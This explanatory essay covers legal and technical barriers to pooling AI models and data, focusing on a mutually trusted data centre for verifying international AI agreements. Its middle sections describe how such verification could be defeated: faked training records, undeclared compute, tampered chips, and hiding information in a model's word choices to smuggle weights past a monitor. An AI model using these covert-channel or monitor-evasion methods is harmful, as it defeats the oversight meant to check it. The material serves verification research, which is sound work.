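Export law restricts a defence contractor even if it sends nothing abroad. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) prohibit sharing technical data about weapons with foreigners without government authorisation, and showing such data to a foreign engineer in the United States counts as an export. If two American contractors pool scans of faulty missile parts to train a model, they may need a licence for a Canadian engineer who can read the scans at the company running the training.

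Since 2020, the regulations have made an exception for data with strong end-to-end encryption. A contractor can send unclassified technical data to foreign servers and store them there without this counting as an export, if the data stay encrypted from sender to recipient, no third party gets the key, and the contractor doesn't knowingly send the data to countries such as China and Russia or store them there. Commercial technology with military uses has a similar exception.

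The exception covers sending and storing data, but an enclave has to decrypt the scans to use them. A contractor could argue that nobody at the cloud company can read them, but the exception doesn't clearly allow this use. Homomorphic encryption fits the rule better because the host computes on data that remain encrypted, though it is far too slow for training a large model. Contractors are likely to choose an American data centre and restrict access to authorised staff.

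Defence contractors have a limited choice of host. When a contractor puts certain sensitive defence information in an outside cloud, Pentagon rules require the cloud company to meet government security standards. A machine in a competitor's office would rarely qualify, however good its enclave. Classified data can be handled only by approved people in approved facilities.

The trained model may itself be controlled if someone can use it to recover technical data about the missile. The contractors would then have to protect every copy as carefully as the original scans, which would remove much of the benefit of sharing the model.

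### Export of model weights

The US government has also tried to control exports of commercial models' weights. A rule published in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, as measured by the computing used to train them, but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

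The government can still intervene in particular cases. Its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. An American developer that lent either model to Mistral through an enclave in Paris could have suddenly lost permission to do so, and the controls would have overridden its contract with Mistral.

Published technology is generally outside the commercial export rules, so open release can be legally simpler than lending a model to one foreign partner. A contractor with technical data on missiles gains little from this exception, because it needs government approval before it can publish the data.

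### Which rule gets in the way of which mechanism

| Mechanism | Competing AI developers | Bank | Hospital | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Section 1 and Article 101 block exchanges of prices or plans, as alleged against Agri Stats | Supervisors need audit rights over an important supplier | HIPAA requires a contract; the GDPR requires a legal basis | ITAR blocks foreign staff without authorisation |
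| Open release | Usually allowed | Privacy law blocks customer records | HIPAA and the GDPR block identifiable records | ITAR blocks technical data without approval |
| Contract | Can't make an illegal agreement legal | Must include audit rights for important services | Can't replace a missing permission or legal basis | Can't replace an export licence |
| Secure enclave | Can't make price-fixing legal | Sealed weights conflict with audit rights | Allowed with the right contract and purpose | The encryption exception may not cover decrypted use |
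| Cryptography and federated learning | Joint pricing models remain illegal | Supervisors may struggle to inspect a divided system | The trained model may still contain personal data | Calculation on encrypted data fits best; a trained model may need a licence |

Most of these rules allow a carefully designed pool, but each additional kind of member makes the design harder because the pool must follow every member's rules at once. If a hospital and a defence contractor trained a model together to read body scans of injured soldiers, the hospital might need the soldiers' permission, the contractor might need to exclude foreign engineers, and the pool could keep only the data that satisfied both requirements.

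## Can rival states share a data centre or a referee?

A court can fine a hospital or a defence contractor that breaks the rules of a pool, but no court can do the same to the United States or China. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority, and either country could veto a UN Security Council attempt to enforce a judgment. If one of them copied the other's model weights, the victim could retaliate or end the cooperation, but it couldn't expect damages.

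The likely thief, an intelligence service, is also more dangerous. It can bribe a technician, tamper with a chip during delivery or wait years for an opening, and it works for the same government that promised not to steal. A private host doesn't solve the problem, because governments can often compel companies on their territory to hand over what they hold.

In the earlier illustration, competitors could accept up to a 4% chance of losing an asset worth 100. If a state thinks the asset is vital to its defence and values it at 10,000, it could accept only a 0.04% chance, or one in 2,500. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise warns that a checking scheme may be reasonable for road-traffic statistics but impractical for state secrets.

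### Allies, middle powers and open rivals

Allies such as the United States and Britain already exchange intelligence, and an ally caught stealing would risk much more than one AI project. But trust between allies has limits. In 2013 the German government learned that the American NSA had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

Middle powers such as France, Canada and Japan have good researchers and some computing power, but each would struggle to pay for a frontier model alone, so they might want to build one together. Money and slow decisions are bigger obstacles for them than espionage.

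The United States and China might want a referee even though they have no need for a joint model. They could promise, for example, to test every model above a certain size for dangerous abilities before using it widely. The referee could check that each keeps the promise without showing either side the other's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether such agreements are politically possible can depend on whether states can verify them.

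### A data centre with two sets of guards

The most developed proposal for a referee is a mutually trusted data centre, a small site that both states trust to keep models secret while they are examined. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces one version to Yonadav Shavit, who suggested a neutral cluster of chips because cryptographic proofs would be too inefficient for large training runs.

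Suppose China declares how it trained a model and the United States wants to check. The following steps combine the plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with the division of control that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

1. During training, Chinese engineers keep a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. They give the Americans a hash of each file, which prevents China from changing the file later but doesn't reveal its contents.
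2. The two countries agree on the hardware and the checking program for a separate site. American staff supply, guard and operate the chips, so China can't rig the result. Chinese guards control the building around them, where they block radio signals, supervise the operators and search everyone who leaves.
3. The Americans choose a few short stretches of the training run at random. China brings in the weights it saved at the start of each stretch, along with the data and code it used next.
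4. The program checks these files against the hashes, repeats each stretch and compares the resulting weights with the ones China saved at the end.
5. The site releases only a verdict on whether they match. Chinese guards make sure that nothing else gets out.

The Americans need to repeat only a small part of the run, because China doesn't know in advance which part they will choose. Suppose China faked 50 of the 1,000 stretches in its record. If the Americans repeat 60, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake, while redoing only 6% of the original computing.

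China needs to trust its own guards and walls, and the United States needs to trust its own chips. This is an advantage over an ordinary enclave, where both would have to trust the same chip. The site could also run an American safety test on the Chinese model and release only "pass" or "fail", so neither the questions nor the weights would change hands.

### How a state might cheat

Even an honest record may not exactly match a repeat of the computation, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The Americans would have to accept a close match, which means some false records could pass. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to fake results without doing the computation, and that the site would need further tests to catch this.

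China could also hide the first half of a long training run by presenting half-trained weights as untrained ones. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing on how to generate the random starting weights, so that the Americans could reproduce them.

A matching record proves that China did the training it declared, but not that its chips did nothing else. To check that, the Americans would need to add up all the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10 units of computing may use 15. A state could claim that the extra 5 went on repetition when it had used them to train something else.

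China might also have a second data centre that it never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding hidden buildings.

### One to six years

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of a mutually trusted data centre as "medium" in November 2024 and estimated that designing and building one would take one to six years. "Medium" means the technology still needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

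The estimate assumes political commitment comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart, who made it, call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Two years have passed without anything like that commitment, so the estimate is more useful as a guide to the engineering than as a forecast. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building such sites among the unsolved tasks.

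States could start sooner if they accepted more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart suggest making up for some of the missing technology with staff who live at the site and have little contact with the outside world. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews with engineers and ordinary intelligence work could also provide some assurance with little preparation. These methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so a government that can threaten its engineers' families has an advantage in hiding one.

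### Chips from a supply chain nobody fully controls

The American staff would supply the chips, but the United States can't be certain of them either. A supplier could hide a harmful circuit in a component design, alter the chemistry of a few transistors, or swap a piece of silicon during packaging. A software update can't remove such changes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to detect tampering and concludes that no single one gives enough protection.

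The site also has to reproduce what the Chinese chips did. If China trained its model on Huawei chips, the Americans could install the same chips, but these might contain a hidden function that falsifies the result. They could ask China to convert its code for American chips, which would make an exact match less likely. Or they could imitate the Huawei chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples.

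A small site at least limits the number of chips that either country has to examine. Baker and colleagues assume a price of $30,000 per chip, so replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid shared chips in the equipment that records what a data centre does. In their design, a device on every cable into a Chinese data centre would compute hashes of all the traffic and send them to the Americans. A simple glass splitter would divide the light in the outgoing fibre, so China could see what the Americans received and confirm that it was only hashes. The Americans could later pick some hashes and require China to produce the matching data at the trusted site. If China had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would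 catch it 96% of the time.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's traffic from a data centre with 100,000 chips would take at most about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of what such a centre costs.

Their main unsolved problem is that information can be hidden in a model's ordinary answers. A language model often has several equally good next words, and a cheat could use the choice between them as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a busy data centre could leak tens of megabits per second this way. At 20 megabits per second, China could smuggle out a secretly trained model with a trillion one-byte parameters in less than five days. The design also assumes that nobody has hidden another cable or a radio in the building. So far, they have simulated part of the device in software, at a small fraction of the speed of a real connection, and are urging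 others to build one.

### Research that rivals could share

Rival states could work together on AI safety research before they agree to inspect each other. Bucknall and colleagues compare four research areas against the four dangers described earlier.

| Area | What could go wrong | How to reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner builds in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance, or learns too much about the other's chips | Develop the methods in public and pay people who find flaws |
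| Protocols | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | A partner uses shared computers to build harmful systems or plants a backdoor in shared software | Share general testing software before sharing computers |
| Evaluations | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities also help a rival improve its models, and hacking tests can reveal national weaknesses | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

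Evaluations are the clearest example of an area where rival states would find it harder to cooperate than on verification methods and protocols. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A state that shared a similar new technique for a safety test would also be helping its rival make its own models more capable.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on judgement, and they assess the dangers without comparing the benefits. They don't tell states to avoid the harder areas. The ranking suggests that the United States and China could design the mutually trusted data centre together more easily than they could use it, because the design is verification research but the finished site would be shared infrastructure that runs evaluations.

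Cold War rivals cooperated on verification. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites to try out ways of measuring explosions. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, states flew over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. The limit on resolution resembles an AI test that releases only an agreed result. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so a good inspection method doesn't guarantee that governments will keep using it.

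### A joint model for the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger pool for middle powers, which it calls "AI bridge powers". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, American AI clusters had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips. The other six members of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000, about 7% as much. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but whether they narrow the gap depends on how much American companies build in the same period.

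The cost of competing is also rising quickly.

| | 2025 | 2028 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten countries could buy the 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each. But leading developers train several large models a year, and Abecassis and colleagues cite other forecasts for the cost of a 2028 cluster that range from $10 billion to hundreds of billions. They accept that the bridge powers couldn't match American spending and would have to bet on cheaper methods and on reliability, which banks and governments may value more than a slightly higher benchmark score.

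By one count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This is weaker evidence of available talent than it seems, because the 87 would include a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, and nobody knows whether a European project could persuade that person to move back.

Most training text is already public, so the countries would pool data mainly by sharing the cost of cleaning it and having experts label it. They could also add government datasets and records licensed from companies.

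### Who would run it and hold the weights

Abecassis and colleagues want a few core laboratories, fewer than there are member countries, so that researchers work together in large enough groups. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff. They might receive equal rights to the results, or rights in proportion to what they put in, somewhat like the contributions to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would oversee the project, but its appointed managers could make decisions without waiting for every government to agree.

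They leave open whether members would each receive the model, use it through a central service or publish it. The choice greatly affects security. If ten countries each hold a copy and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 40%. A single central copy would be easier to guard, but the host country could cut off the others, which is the kind of dependence members want to escape.

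The plan wouldn't make members independent of the United States at first, because they would still need American-designed chips. It also depends on governments acting together much faster than they usually do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the fusion project ITER is nine years behind schedule. An AI model delayed that long would be too outdated to compete.

Open models are a cheaper alternative. Abecassis and colleagues argue that licences can restrict their use, and that national security agencies will press developers to stop publishing the most capable ones. The agencies may still do so, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 despite the model's hacking skills. The best open model is only about three months behind the frontier, so a project costing tens of billions would give its members a small lead at best.

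The stronger reason to build a joint project is security of supply, since Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that members could be cut off. But a country gets the same protection by running open models on its own chips, so the joint project becomes much more attractive only if open releases stop.

### Urenco's black boxes

States have shared a dangerous secret technology before. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms, which can be used to fuel a power station or, after much more spinning, to make a bomb. The three countries set up a company, Urenco, to enrich uranium, and a committee of their governments to supervise how the company used and transferred the technology.

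France later joined part of the arrangement. Since 2006, Urenco and a French company have jointly owned the firm that makes the centrifuges. France uses them in its own enrichment plant but receives them as "black boxes", without the designs. The plant's operators can run the sealed machines and measure what goes in and comes out, but only the manufacturer's authorised staff may learn how they work.

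The secret did leak, but through a person rather than a machine. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed years, special materials and a worldwide buying network before it could use them to make weapons.

A thief could copy a model's weights and use them immediately on any suitable chips, while the owner would still have every file. With a centrifuge, by contrast, inspectors can attach a seal and check whether anyone has broken it. A model's answers can also be used to train a competing model, whereas a buyer can't learn how to build a centrifuge from enriched uranium.

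The comparison works better for hardware. A state could host another country's AI servers in sealed cases and let only the supplier's staff repair them. The host must also be unable to read the weights in the servers' memory, but researchers have recently shown that someone with physical access can do this cheaply. Urenco's founders were also military allies, so their arrangement is a good model for the bridge powers, which could copy its supervising committee, but a much weaker one for the United States and China.

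### What states share in 2026

National AI institutes mostly share tests and results. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In its first joint exercise, an international network of institutes founded in November 2024 used testing software from Britain and Singapore to examine Meta's Llama 3.1. The model's weights were already public, so no government had to trust another with a secret model. In 2025 members tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

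Singapore's 2026 double-blind test of Gemini went further in one respect, because it hid a foreign institute's questions from Google, the American developer. But Google chose to take part, and Singapore is friendly to the United States. China did not help found the network.

Governments have also begun to promise to warn one another. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, and others can still join. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

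President Emmanuel Macron said participants in the Paris talks supported independent public assessments of advanced models and faster alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Alerts are a sensible place to start because a warning that a model has broken into a hospital's computers helps every recipient and doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

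Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the Call is too weak. The Call commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the alerts won't automatically reach the two governments with the most powerful AI industries.

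American and Chinese researchers have cooperated much more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that scientists from the two countries write more papers together than those from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety. The two governments held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to show the other anything, and neither can check whether the other is keeping to it. Official cooperation has since become harder, as American agencies have accused Chinese developers of copying models and Beijing has questioned the safety of NVIDIA's chips.

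### A trial in which both sides try to cheat

Two allies, such as Britain and France, could build a small version of the trusted data centre and test it by trying to cheat. One team would bring in a secret file and a partly faked training record. The other would operate the chips, look for the fakes and try to smuggle the file out. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and adversarial tests of this kind. If skilled teams failed to cheat for a year, the design would deserve much more confidence than it does now.

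The United States and China could then repeat the trial with models whose weights are already public, such as Llama and Kimi. Neither would lose a secret if the site's security failed, and each could learn whether the other's guards and technicians followed the rules. They could move on to old unpublished models before risking current ones.

Export controls could give some of the equipment an earlier trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using them to test ways of checking where chips are and who uses them, before states rely on these methods in a treaty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *hardware ai governance lab* planned to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and to support working prototypes later.

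The middle powers could test their plan without waiting for any of this. They could offer jobs to the 87 researchers and see how many accept, then train one model on the computers they already have. If the model came within three months of the frontier, the case for buying a $20 billion cluster would be much stronger.
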